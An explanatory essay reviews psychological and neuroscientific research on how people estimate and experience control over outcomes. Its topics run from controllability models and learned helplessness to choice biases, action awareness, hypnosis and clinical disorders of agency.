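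Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, propose that the brain weighs the two systems by how well they predict reward. The Pavlovian system learns how often each cue leads to reward, θ(cue), and the instrumental system learns this for each combination of cue and action, θ(cue, action). L is the logarithm of the odds that rewards are uncontrollable. After each trial it changes as follows:

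```
after a reward:   L ← L + log( θ(cue) / θ(cue, action) )
after no reward:  L ← L + log( (1 − θ(cue)) / (1 − θ(cue, action)) )
```

Suppose a cue has led to reward half the time overall, but three-quarters of the time when a person pressed a key. If she presses and gets the reward, the odds that she lacks control fall by a third, since 0.5/0.75 is 2/3. If she presses and gets nothing, the odds double. Rewards after pressing are three times as common as failures, so over many trials she will conclude that she has control.

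The probability of having no control, w, is then the Pavlovian system's weight in choosing the action. Suppose that, after a certain cue, waiting is rewarded 75% of the time and pressing 25% of the time. The Pavlovian system assigns a value of 0.5 to pressing, simply because the cue often precedes reward, and 0 to waiting.

- If w is 0.2, pressing is worth (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.30 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, so she will usually wait.
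- If w is 0.6, pressing is worth (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.40 and waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, so she will usually press, although she has learned exactly the same about both actions.

To test this, Dorfman and Gershman had people online learn whether to press the space bar for each of several coloured squares. Pressing earned a reward 75% of the time for one square, and not pressing did so for another. A third square varied the amount of control. Pressing for it earned a reward 80% of the time in the high-control condition and 50% in the low-control condition, where neither response was better. As predicted, people were more biased towards pressing in the low-control condition. The differences were small, at 0.31 standard deviations among 185 people and 0.18 among 129, and only just statistically significant. The bias also faded as people gained experience, which fits the model,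 because the instrumental system needs more data before its extra detail becomes useful.

However, the third square also changed how frequent and predictable the reward was. A reward that comes half the time is harder to predict than one that comes 80% of the time, so uncertainty might have produced some of the difference. Ligneul and colleagues designed their houses partly to avoid this problem, which affected several earlier tasks. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* objects to the formula because its estimate fluctuates noticeably even when a person's actual control stays the same.

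### Learned helplessness and its reversal

In the 1960s, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania found that dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have ended by jumping over a low barrier. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier suspected that the lack of control, rather than the shocks themselves, had caused this. They compared three groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, but nothing it did affected them. The third group received no shocks. Only dogs in the second group later failed to learn to escape.

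Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that relief was equally likely whatever they did, and expected the same in future. They called this learned helplessness. On this theory, the dogs had correctly estimated that they had no control, then applied that estimate to a situation where they did have control. Earlier experience of escapable shock protected dogs from the effect.

More than fifty years later, Baratta and colleagues, who include both Seligman and Maier, reverse the explanation. They now think that prolonged shock makes animals passive and fearful by default, and that animals learn that they do have control. The evidence comes mostly from male rats that could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Inescapable shocks strongly activated the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem that releases serotonin. Escapable shocks did not, because part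 of the medial prefrontal cortex detected that the rat had control and inhibited the raphe. The new account also explains why helplessness usually lasts only two or three days, since the raphe stays oversensitive for about that long. This short duration is hard to explain if the animal has learned a lasting fact about the world.

Two experiments separated having control from detecting it, and showed that the brain's signal of control protected rats whether or not it was accurate. When researchers silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, rats learned as quickly as usual to end their shocks by turning the wheel, but they later became as passive as rats that had had no control. When researchers instead activated the region during inescapable shocks, the rats escaped well afterwards.

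The first of these results also shows that a rat can learn what to do without the prefrontal control signal, although some other part of its brain might still estimate control. The silenced rats still learned an effective action. Female rats did the same without any intervention, turning the wheel as well as males but gaining no protection from it. Baratta and colleagues attribute this to a habit system, which repeats a response that relief has followed, whether or not the response caused the relief. When they blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, the females relied more on the goal-directed system and were protected too. Relying on habit makes behavior less flexible, because a habit persists after the action has stopped working.

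Ligneul and colleagues looked for similar effects in people. Before exploring the houses, 27 participants learned which keys would prevent mild shocks, and another 27 received the same shocks whatever they pressed. The second group then needed more evidence before treating a house as controllable, and this effect was strongest in participants who had been anxious beforehand. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower the control estimate after four moves in the controllable house from 0.87 to 0.48, even if the person had seen exactly the same things. The second group's overall accuracy was not reliably worse. Ligneul thinks these participants may simply have been rational, because they had just learned that their actions made no difference.

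Ligneul and colleagues describe this as a downward bias after inescapable shocks. But they had no third group without shocks, so they cannot rule out that escapable shocks raised the other group's expectations of control. The newer theory of helplessness would suggest such an increase.

### Using confidence to explain a failure

Animals in these experiments could tell whether the shock stopped when they acted, but people often receive unreliable feedback. The University of Oxford's *Brain imaging study reveals how we decide whether we are in control* gives the example of an archer who misses the target and has to decide whether to correct her technique or allow for the wind.

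Liu, Spiering and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Two prefrontal-subcortical circuits estimate controllability and reflect its impact on learning*. Participants judged whether a screen contained more blue or orange dots, rated their confidence and then received feedback on whether they were right. The feedback was genuine on 90% of trials in controllable blocks, but on only 10% in uncontrollable blocks, where it was otherwise random. Participants had to work out which kind of block they were in.

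Participants' confidence in their answers helped them judge whether feedback was genuine. Suppose that a participant thinks genuine and random feedback equally likely, and that random feedback is negative half the time. If she is 95% sure of her answer and gets negative feedback, the probability that the feedback was genuine is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If she was only 60% sure, it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. These figures are illustrative, but participants did reason in this direction, attributing negative feedback to chance when they had been confident and to themselves when they had not.

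Brain scans of 22 people linked these judgements to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, high on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and to its interaction with the dorsal raphe nucleus, which also matters in helpless rats. The team then used magnetic pulses to disrupt the prefrontal region in another 20 people, who became slower to work out whether the feedback reflected their performance. Liu and colleagues also found that estimates of control were associated with widespread changes in the brain's response to outcomes, including in areas involved in assigning credit.

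Disturbing the region with stimulation impaired the learning of control, slowing participants' estimates without eliminating them. This does not show that people needed to feel in control. Participants could consciously rate their confidence, but the ratings concerned their answers about the dots, not their influence over the feedback.

### Failing on purpose

Control is especially hard to estimate when several people contribute to one result. Spiering, Trier and colleagues (2025), in *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, had participants play simple games alongside a fictitious partner, for instance pressing a button when they thought a hidden ball had passed a mark. They saw only a joint score:

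```
score = (own performance × control) + (partner's performance × (1 − control))
```

A middling score could mean that both had done moderately well, or that one had done badly and the other well. Participants sometimes played badly on purpose to tell these cases apart. If their performance is zero, the first term disappears, and the score drops by their usual performance multiplied by their control. Dividing the drop by their usual performance gives their control.

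For example, suppose a participant normally performs at 60 and her partner at 50. If her control is 20%, the score is 12 + 40 = 52 when she tries and 40 when she fails on purpose. The drop of 12, divided by 60, gives 0.2, her share of control. If her control is 80%, the score falls from 58 to 10, a drop of 48, and 48/60 is 0.8.

The 31 people who played in a scanner deliberately failed between a quarter and a third of trials when the score was ambiguous, but under 4% when they played alone and had nothing to find out. They rated themselves, their partner and their control more accurately after deliberate failures. The strategy was less common online, where only 36 of 69 participants provided usable data on it.

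Spiering and colleagues also simulated a learner that saw the same scores but treated the deliberate failures as its best efforts. Its inferences about control showed the opposite pattern from the participants'. To learn about control in this way, a system must therefore record what it was trying to do as well as what happened. The participants could report how often they had failed on purpose, so they were aware of the strategy, but a computer program could keep the same record without awareness.

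People who know how much control they have can use that knowledge for credit assignment, which means working out which of their actions, if any, deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. In another part of the experiment, the screen displayed each participant's level of control. When a score was unexpectedly good or bad, participants revised their opinion of their own ability more if they had more control, and their opinion of the partner more if they had less. Because they had read their level of control off a screen, they were conscious of it and could use it without having to feel in control.

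People differ in how they make these inferences. In the doctoral thesis *Control and causal learning in the human brain*, Spiering reports that people with schizotypal traits, which resemble mild features of schizophrenia, made more use of their deliberate failures when estimating control. This brought them closer to the best possible learner. But when they thought they had little control, they failed to attribute outcomes to themselves.

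### Learning from chosen and imposed actions

People learn differently from an outcome depending on whether they chose the action that led to it. Jeffrey Cockburn, Anne Collins and Michael Frank showed this in 2014 with 80 participants, who learned how often Japanese characters won or lost points. As Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015) explain in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, participants chose freely between characters from one set, while the computer chose for them from a second set. The computer copied the choices and results from the first set, so each freely chosen character had a counterpart in the second set with the same history of choices and results.

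When participants later had to pick between twins, they preferred the one they had chosen freely, but only if it had won more often than it had lost. The twins had matched records because otherwise participants might have preferred the one they had chosen simply because it was better.

Cockburn and his colleagues explain the preference as a side effect of credit assignment. When an unexpected reward arrives, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens connections between neurons, but it should strengthen only those that led to the rewarded action. According to Brown University (2014), the team proposed that a brain region that helps release a selected action also amplifies the dopamine signal at that moment, so rewards have a larger effect when they follow a choice. A gene that affects how the striatum, a reward-learning area, responds to dopamine predicted for which options the preference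 was strongest.

Niv and colleagues accept that the genetic result links the preference to learning in this part of the brain, but point out that it does not identify the mechanism. People may pay more attention when they must choose well to earn a reward than when they follow instructions. *My choice, my actions (2024)*, which recorded electrical brain activity during learning, supports a role for choice itself. People monitored outcomes more closely after free choices, and the usefulness of the outcomes did not explain the difference.

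In *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices*, Chambon, Théro and colleagues (2020) compared how people learn from gains and losses, using four experiments with about a hundred participants in all. Participants gave more weight to gains than to losses after free choices, but weighted both equally after imposed ones. The team calls the extra weight on gains a choice-confirmation bias because it favours evidence that one chose well.

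A simple learning rule shows how such a bias could help or harm. Suppose that an option pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and that after each outcome the learner moves its value V some fraction of the way towards that outcome. If the fraction is α⁺ after a gain and α⁻ after a loss, V settles around the point where the upward and downward changes balance:

```
p·α⁺·(1 − V) = (1 − p)·α⁻·V

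V = p·α⁺ / (p·α⁺ + (1 − p)·α⁻)
```

With equal fractions, V equals p, which is correct. If gains count double, V is 2p/(1 + p), which is too high whenever the reward is uncertain. Options rewarded 10% and 30% of the time then have values of 0.18 and 0.46. The gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.28, so someone whose choices are a little erratic will pick the better one more often. Options rewarded 70% and 90% of the time have values of 0.82 and 0.95, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. The bias therefore makes poor options easier to tell apart and good ones harder.

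It can also make her stick with her own choices when an imposed option is better. If an option she chose herself gives a reward 80% of the time, she would value it at 0.89, but she would value an imposed one that gives a reward 85% of the time at its true 0.85, so she would prefer the worse option. The simple rule is incomplete, because it would also inflate the value of poor options, and Cockburn's participants showed no preference for those. His team's fuller model, which has separate pathways for promoting and suppressing actions, predicts this exception.

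In computer simulations of the tasks used by Valérian Chambon and colleagues, agents with the bias earned the most and performed more consistently, according to ENS's *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020). Chambon attributes this to the bias reinforcing the actions most likely to meet the individual's needs. But people do not seem to apply it selectively. The science writer Michele Solis reports that participants showed it whether rewards were plentiful or scarce, and that Stefano Palminteri, who led the work with Chambon, thinks it may be "hardwired".

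Some of the bias may also come from something other than learning. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran warn in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* that researchers can confuse asymmetric learning with a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Someone who sticks with an option after a loss may have given the loss too little weight, or may have learned from it fully and repeated the choice anyway.

None of this requires the learner to feel that she chose. In Cockburn's model, selecting an action amplifies the dopamine signal, and *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (2022) presents evidence from several species that such biases are not confined to high-level beliefs. Researchers have shown that an estimate of control plays a role, but they have rarely tested whether anyone must feel that control. Letting people choose changes what they do and what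 they attend to, as well as how much control they feel. Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues (2021) suggest in *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* that researchers could isolate the feeling more clearly by giving participants an illusion of control while leaving their actual control unchanged. Even then, a participant who believes the illusion has both a higher estimate of her control and a stronger feeling of it.

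## Why actions that produce effects are chosen more often

An estimate of control helps people decide what to learn from and how carefully to act. Control could also affect selection more directly if people prefer actions that have an effect. The woman in the cold office might favour a button that lights up over one that doesn't, even if neither changes the temperature. Eitam, Kennedy and Higgins (2013), in *Motivation from control*, argued that people are sensitive to information about how much control they have (control feedback) as well as whether they got what they wanted (outcome feedback).

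In one task, targets appeared on a screen and participants pressed the key that matched each target's position as quickly as they could. A correct press turned the target white for 100 ms before it disappeared. Participants pressed faster when this flash came immediately than when it came 300 or 600 ms later. The flash brought no reward, and the difference in speed remained when the experimenters told participants the flash was irrelevant and when a running score already showed how well they were doing.

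Tanaka, Watanabe and Tanaka (2020), in *Immediate action effects motivate actions based on the stimulus–response relationship*, repeated the comparison with 72 people in three groups. In two groups, a press, even a wrong one, made the target vanish without flashing, either at once or 600 ms later. In the third, the target kept falling. People whose targets vanished at once responded faster than people in the other two groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. The study therefore gave no evidence that an effect delayed by 600 ms sped up responses.

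### Choosing the key that does something

To study which action people select, rather than how fast they perform an instructed one, Noam Karsh and Baruch Eitam let participants choose between keys. In *I control therefore I do* (2015), they asked participants to press one of four keys at random whenever a signal appeared. For one group, each key had a different chance of producing a visual effect: 0%, 30%, 60% or 90%. These participants pressed the keys that were more likely to produce the effect more often and faster, which made them worse at the task because they were supposed to use all four equally. Karsh and Eitam compare the pattern to the effect of tangible rewards and suggest that this "reward from control" might help explain why people play arcade games for so long.

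An independent team found a much weaker preference. In *The influence of action–outcome contingency on motivation from control*, Penton, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave 56 people keys with the same four probabilities, but also made the effect, a white dot, appear by itself on 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of trials. Over the whole experiment, people made 24.7% of their presses on the key that never produced the dot and 26.1% on the key that produced it most often, a difference of about seven presses in 480. The difference was statistically significant only in an analysis that combined all the conditions. However, the researchers had excluded nine people whose choices were unusually uneven, some of whom may have liked the effective keys most.

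### Two routes from control to action

Karsh and Eitam explain their results with what they call the control-based response selection framework, which they set out in the book chapter *Motivation from Control* (2015). It contains two routes:

- When the comparator finds that the result of a movement matches the prediction, the match strengthens the motor command that produced it. People then carry out that movement faster. This route is sensitive to when and where the effect appears, and needs no belief about control.
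- People also work out that they caused an event ("I did it"). This conclusion makes them more likely to choose the same action again. It depends more on what they know about the situation, including whether the effect would have happened anyway.

The framework predicts that dots appearing by themselves should change which key people choose but not how fast they press it. The comparator makes a prediction only when there is a movement, so when a dot appears without one, there is no prediction to compare it with. In *How agency shapes behavior and performance*, Karsh (2026) cites experiments by his own group that support this account.

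Penton and colleagues found the opposite. The dots that appeared by themselves altered the pattern of response times but had no detectable influence on choice. When no such dots appeared, people took 532 ms to press the useless key and 522 ms to press the most effective one, and this orderly difference disappeared when the dots became common. Penton and colleagues still consider their results compatible with the framework because they assume the extra dots weakened an implicit sense of agency but not an explicit one, though they measured neither. If the framework is compatible with both patterns, neither pattern is strong evidence for it.

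Tanaka and colleagues raise a different objection. In their later experiments, people pressed the same key faster in response to a stimulus that usually led to an immediate effect than to one that led to a late effect. A stronger motor command would have sped up the press in both cases. They conclude that immediate effects strengthen the link between a stimulus and a response.

### Karsh's three experiments

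Karsh tested for such links in two experiments. In the first, 24 students watched red and blue circles fall down a screen. Each circle contained an arrow, and the students pressed the left or right key to match it. For the first 200 trials, a correct press produced a white flash only with certain pairings of colour and key, such as left for a red circle and right for a blue one. For the next 200, the flash depended on the key alone. The second experiment, with another 24 students, was the same except that correct presses that would have produced no flash in the first experiment produced one 600 ms late.

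During the first 200 trials, the flash did not make the students faster in either experiment. In the first experiment, their response times were 509 ms with the flash and 508 ms without it, and they made slightly more mistakes with it. The table gives average response times for the last 200 trials, with the percentage of correct responses in brackets.

| Did this pairing produce an immediate flash before? | Flash now | First experiment | Second experiment |
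|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Immediate | 525 ms (87%) | 570 ms (87%) |
| No | Immediate | 503 ms (93%) | 553 ms (92%) |
| Yes | None, or late | 510 ms (90%) | 562 ms (87%) |
| No | None, or late | 535 ms (83%) | 576 ms (83%) |

When the key no longer produced an immediate flash, the students did better with pairings that had produced one before. Karsh takes this as evidence that control feedback had strengthened those pairings. But when the key did produce an immediate flash, the students were slower with the same pairings. Karsh had not predicted this, and suggests that the old rule interfered with learning the new one.

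The students may instead have responded faster because they paid more attention to a colour whose rule had changed, which would not require a stronger link between colour and key. If red–left and blue–right had produced the flash for a student, and the left key now always produces it, the rule is the same for red circles, since left still produces a flash and right still doesn't, but it has reversed for blue circles. Her two slow conditions are the two with red circles, and her two fast ones are the two with blue circles. The students were thus about 24 ms faster in the first experiment, and 16 ms faster in the second, with the colour whose rule had changed, regardless of the key.

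The third experiment avoids this problem because no flashes appeared in its final phase. Its 55 students responded in 591 ms and were correct 87% of the time with pairings that had earlier produced a flash, compared with 594 ms and 86% with the others. Both differences were statistically significant but very small.

### Preferring an effect without knowing the rule

The third experiment also tested choice. In its first phase, the circles had no arrows, and Karsh told the students to pick either key at random, without planning. Random choice would have produced a flash on half of their presses, but 68% produced one (95% confidence interval 62% to 74%). The students were 10 ms slower on the presses that produced a flash, so the flash made an action more likely without making it faster.

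Afterwards, Karsh asked the students which combinations of colour and key had produced the flash. Thirty of them identified both correctly, and 78% of their choices had produced it, compared with 56% for the other 25. Karsh concludes that knowing the rule strengthens the preference but is not necessary for it.

For a student to favour the left key for red circles and the right key for blue ones, her brain must have registered which presses had an effect. If she cannot report which presses did, then a control signal could influence what people select even when they are not aware of the information it carries.

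But the evidence for this is weak. The confidence interval for the 25 students runs from 49% to 63%, which includes chance. The result is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only deviations in the predicted direction (p = 0.03); the usual two-tailed test would give about 0.06. Some of these students may also have known half the rule. A student who knew to press left for red circles but picked at random for blue ones would produce a flash 75% of the time. If six of the 25 did this and the other 19 chose at random, the average would be exactly 56%. Others may have known the rule but forgotten it by the time they were asked, since 200 trials without a flash came between the choices and the question.

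Even a clear result would concern knowledge of the rule, not the feeling of control. A student who couldn't say which pairings worked still saw the circle flash the moment she pressed a key, and may have felt each time that she had caused it, but Karsh did not ask about this. Penton and colleagues also acknowledge that they inferred, but did not test, that the sense of agency linked the dots to people's responses.

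### The value of having a choice

Control feedback comes after an action, but even before people know what will follow, they may value being able to choose. The psychologists Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado found in 2011 that the prospect of a choice activated brain areas involved in reward, and argued that the opportunity to choose is therefore rewarding in itself. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* similarly reports that a cue announcing a choice activated the putamen, part of the striatum, more than a cue announcing no choice. *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* describes an earlier finding by Delgado that the striatum responds more strongly to rewards that depend on people's own behaviour.

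These scans are indirect evidence that people value choice. The putamen also helps to control movement, and the cue announcing a choice also activated the supplementary motor area and the cerebellum, so some of the activity may come from preparing to decide and act. In addition, choosing usually lets people take the better option, and a brain that has learned this might respond to the prospect of any choice, even one that makes no difference. Stronger evidence would be people giving up money for a choice that could not improve their results.

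A preference for having a choice would affect which situations people seek out. The woman might prefer an office with a thermostat to one with a fixed temperature. But once she is there, it gives her no reason to pick the thermostat over the jumper, since she would be choosing either way.

### Is the flash just pleasant or informative?

The flash's effect on speed is hard to explain as confirmation that people pressed the right key, which would be unrelated to control. A late flash carries the same information, a running score already supplied it, and Tanaka and colleagues' targets vanished after wrong presses as well. In the tasks with free choice, there was no right key.

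Of Karsh and Eitam's four keys, participants favoured the one that produced a flash 90% of the time. Curiosity about what the keys do should have drawn them instead to the key that worked 60% of the time, because its result was the hardest to predict. Curiosity could still explain some of the early presses, before people had learned what to expect.

People may just enjoy seeing something happen, and this explanation is harder to exclude. The effect of delay does not rule it out, since a pleasant event also reinforces an action less when it comes late. Tanaka and colleagues removed the flash, which makes the effect less striking, but clearing a target off the screen may be satisfying too. To compare the flash with a clear reward, Karsh, Hemed and colleagues (2020) varied both whether a response had an effect and how much money it was worth in the six experiments of *The Differential Impact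 of a Response's Effectiveness and its Monetary Value*. According to Karsh's later summary, the speeding of responses depends less on money than on the timing and predictability of the effect. If the flash worked as a small reward, a larger reward should have sped responses up more. *Attention Probes May Inflate Real Effects and Create Pseudoeffects* (2025), which reassesses another of the group's studies, likewise suggests that predictable effects reinforce responses through a mechanism distinct from reward.

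Both results concern speed. When people choose between keys, the flash most resembles an ordinary reward, and the simpler explanation, that people just like flashes, remains possible. Whether people like flashes or want control, they would press the keys that produce flashes, and would have less reason to do so if flashes also appeared by themselves. The two explanations make different predictions when people can choose between a key that flashes whenever they press it and a key that produces the same number of flashes at unpredictable moments. People who like flashes should have no preference, provided they enjoy unexpected flashes as much as expected ones, while people who value control should prefer the first key.

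## Choosing and acting without feeling in control

Karsh's experiments don't establish whether people need to feel in control to select an action. Testing this directly requires people who select an action without feeling in control. Choice blindness and magicians' forcing involve the reverse, since people claim choices that were not fully theirs.

A person who seems to have chosen an action without feeling in control may have felt in control and forgotten it by the time anyone asked. Or her brain may not have selected the movement, as when someone else lifts her arm.

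### Moves that players could not report

In *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, Jin, Agdali and colleagues (2026) tried to observe people acting without awareness. The team, from Hal Blumenfeld's laboratory at Yale, had 67 adults solve puzzles in which they freed a red block by sliding other blocks out of its way. A video played behind the board, and players had to remember as much of it as they could. They had practised the puzzles on an earlier day, so their play could be partly automatic.

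Every few moves the board disappeared for 2 to 8 seconds, and half the time a quiz followed. The player picked her last move from four pictured moves and then marked on a scale how certain she was. A preprint of the study, Jin, Agdali and colleagues (2024), adds that she had only three seconds to pick, to discourage her from working the move out from the puzzle. The team sorted the moves as follows:

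- A move counted as aware if the player identified it correctly and her confidence was in the top quarter of her ratings for that session.
- A move counted as unaware if she identified it wrongly and her confidence was in the bottom quarter.

These rules excluded about 60% of the 9,962 quizzes. Players were right 90.8% of the time when they were most confident and 31.7% when they were least confident, where guessing would give 25%. If they knew the move on a fraction k of the least confident trials and guessed on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.317, so k is about 0.09. Requiring a wrong answer removes the trials where they knew the move. But a quarter of a player's moves always fall in her bottom quarter for confidence, however alert she is, so the experiment cannot measure how often people move without awareness.

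Scalp electrodes gave usable recordings from 57 players. The table shows the main differences in voltage, timed from the key press that confirmed a move.

| Signal | Timing | Aware moves compared with unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Positive voltage over the back of the head | 900 to 400 ms before | Smaller |
| Slow negative voltage over the back of the head | From 600 ms before | No reliable difference |
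| Positive voltage over the front of the head, linked to starting a movement | Last 100 ms before | Larger |
| N140, linked to feeling a touch | About 120 ms after | Larger |
| P300, linked to attention and reporting | About 350 ms after | Larger |

Jin and colleagues conclude that awareness of an action depends on both signals that launch it and sensations that follow it. Awareness also depended on alertness. Players' pupils narrowed and their awareness declined over the session, and the moves they were aware of making tended to come in stretches of four or five minutes.

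The confirming key press was the last step of a move, after the player had already clicked on a block and shifted it. When the team aligned the recordings with the click instead, they found no significant difference between aware and unaware moves. The results therefore give no evidence that players chose a block differently when they were unaware of it.

These players may have been unaware of their moves, or they may have forgotten them before the quiz. Longer delays before the quiz lowered awareness, so some forgetting took place. Jin and colleagues reply that brain signals differed between aware and unaware moves within a few hundred milliseconds of the move, and even before it, and that these signals looked the same for short and long delays. Awareness also declined gradually with delay, with no sign of a sudden loss in the first two seconds. But early signals can't separate the two explanations.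 Brain activity while people study a word also differs according to whether they will remember it later, even though they see every word. A player could have been briefly aware of a move that her brain barely stored, and the team acknowledges that it cannot exclude very rapid forgetting.

Being unaware of a move is also different from lacking a sense of agency. The quiz tested whether players knew which block had moved and where, not whether they had felt in control. A driver who cannot remember the last roundabout would still believe they had been steering. Likewise, the players may have felt throughout that they were playing the game, without noticing each move. Their puzzles used only ten layouts, so some of the unaware moves may have been habits that required no comparison of options.

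### Corrections that people do not notice

Asking people about a movement as soon as they finish it leaves less time for forgetting. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) did this in the line-drawing experiment described earlier, reported in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*. They tilted the visible line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees; the threshold of about 15 degrees comes from later work with larger tilts. After each line, the 13 participants said which way their hand had gone. They greatly underestimated how far it had veered, and nine got even the direction wrong. They did little better when they had to show the direction by drawing it with their eyes closed.

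Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu (2010) describe a larger distortion in *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness*. Thirteen people used a joystick to keep a square over a moving circle. To move the square 20 centimetres, they had to move the joystick 6 centimetres in one session and as much as 24 in another, and none of them noticed the change. Carota and colleagues infer that people are mainly aware of what they intend to do, and notice the details only when they miss their goal.

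People may still retain usable information about corrections they did not notice making. Carota and colleagues cite an experiment in which people unknowingly changed course towards a target that had jumped, yet reproduced the bend in their path when asked to repeat the movement.

In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) had thirty-one participants steer a cursor to a target while a program bent its path on most trials, by about 20 degrees on average. Participants always reached the target but did not report about a third of the deviations. The further the cursor had strayed, the less confident they were when they said nothing had been wrong. They were also cautious about reporting deviations, so their yes-or-no answers made them look less aware than they were.

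People who make corrections without noticing them presumably still feel that the action as a whole is theirs. A defender of the strongest claim could therefore say that people must feel in control of the whole action but need not feel in control of its parts.

### Actions that hypnosis makes feel involuntary

Hypnotic suggestion can remove the feeling of control over an entire action. For example, a hypnotist might tell a woman that her arm is getting lighter and will float up by itself. Her arm goes up, and she reports that she did not raise it. About one in ten adults responds strongly to such suggestions.

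She has to understand the words before her arm rises, and her response serves the aim of following the suggestion, so the movement is not a reflex. Responses can also depend on the situation. In 1954, the psychologist Seymour Fisher told hypnotised people that afterwards they would scratch their right ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". They did so while the experiment seemed to be running. When he implied that it was over and used the word in conversation, most stopped, and they started again when he implied that it had resumed. In a later experiment by Martin Orne and his co-workers, however, some people kept responding outside the experimental setting.

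The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner explain such cases by separating an intention from awareness of it. On their theory, the woman intends to raise her arm but falsely believes that she does not intend to. Her brain would then select and control the action as usual, and she would lack only the knowledge that she was doing so. Such a case comes close to what is needed to test whether the sense of agency is necessary for selecting actions.

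Her report may be less simple, though, because the wording "your arm is rising" invites her to describe her own act as something that happens to her, and a cooperative person may accept that description afterwards. Some evidence suggests that such reports are more than relabelling. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, David Oakley and Chris Frith scanned highly hypnotisable people who moved an arm but had been given the suggestion, which they believed, that a pulley was lifting it. Parts of the parietal cortex and cerebellum were more active than when the same people knowingly made the same movement, as if the brain had not dampened the sensations in the usual way. This difference supports their reports but does not prove that they felt no control at all.

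### Four clinical conditions

A patient with an anarchic hand has one hand that performs well-formed acts she does not want. It may reach for a stranger's food or undo the buttons that her other hand has just fastened. These acts suit the objects in front of her but not her plans, and she may hold the hand down with the other one. She knows that the hand is hers and sees exactly what it is doing, but she has no sense of agency over its actions. Her position is the opposite of that of Jin and colleagues' players. The usual cause is damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe, to the fibres joining the two halves of the brain, or to both. Patients often have trouble stopping the unwanted acts, releasing objects and coordinating their hands.

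In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described utilisation behaviour, in which patients with frontal-lobe damage use whatever objects come within reach, even when they have no reason to. A patient already wearing spectacles may put on a second pair that the doctor lays in front of him, and then a third. The objects seem to determine which actions he performs, much as they do for an anarchic hand. But he does not struggle or complain that his hands are out of control, and if asked, he may say that he thought he was supposed to use the spectacles. He plans poorly and fails to hold back actions that his surroundings prompt.

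Anarchic hand and utilisation behaviour both produce actions that fit an object but serve no plan, yet only the patient with an anarchic hand protests. A sense of agency that seems normal evidently does not protect a person from selecting actions poorly. The neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala and his co-workers proposed that damage to the supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, produces an anarchic hand when it affects one side and utilisation behaviour when it affects both. If so, the patient with an anarchic hand may protest because enough of her frontal lobe remains intact for her to have a plan, and the hand's actions conflict with it.

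Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control: a patient may pick up a pen or comb his hair and report that an outside force is moving his arm. The action is often ordinary and may suit the situation. In 1997, Sean Spence and his co-workers scanned such patients while they moved a joystick in directions they chose. Patients reported alien control during the task, although their own brains were selecting the directions. This is one of the clearest examples of selection continuing while the sense of agency is disturbed, but the patients had no consequences to weigh when choosing a direction.

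These patients also have difficulty monitoring their movements. In a joystick game devised by Chris Frith and John Done, patients with delusions of control corrected fewer mistakes than other people when they could not see the results, but did much better when they could see them. This fits the idea that they had lost an internal prediction of their movements, one of the comparator's two inputs. A faint sense that a movement is unfamiliar does not by itself make someone conclude that another agent is causing it, but these patients' illness also affects their beliefs and reasoning.

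People with depersonalisation feel detached from themselves, often as if they were robots or were watching someone else speak and act. They can work, hold conversations and make complicated decisions, sometimes for years. Unlike patients with delusions of control, they know that nobody else is moving them, so they still judge that they are the agents of their actions, even though their feeling of agency is weaker. Many also report numbed emotions, and tests have found mild problems with attention and memory in some groups.

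If depersonalisation completely removed the feeling of control, it would be the best evidence that people can compare consequences without that feeling. A depersonalised woman in the cold office could weigh putting on the jumper against turning up the thermostat and choose sensibly. But she would probably say that it was "as if" she had no control, and she might say the same if the feeling were only weakened or unfamiliar.

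### Urges and movements produced by a current

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain of an awake patient to find areas they should not remove. For *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (1991), Fried, Katz and colleagues applied currents through electrodes on the inner surface of the brain in 13 people with epilepsy. According to the review *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, a weak current to the supplementary motor area could give a patient an urge to move a particular body part, and a stronger current at the same point made the corresponding muscles contract.

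The review concludes that the urge to move is part of the actual preparation for a movement, not an illusion that arises late, from a decision made elsewhere. The results link the urge to preparation, but a weak current might start the preparation and cause the urge only as a side effect.

In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) found that stimulating the right parietal cortex of the surgical patients mentioned earlier gave them a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips and talk. The patients did not move in either case, even when they believed they had. Stimulating the premotor cortex did make patients move, but they firmly denied having done so.

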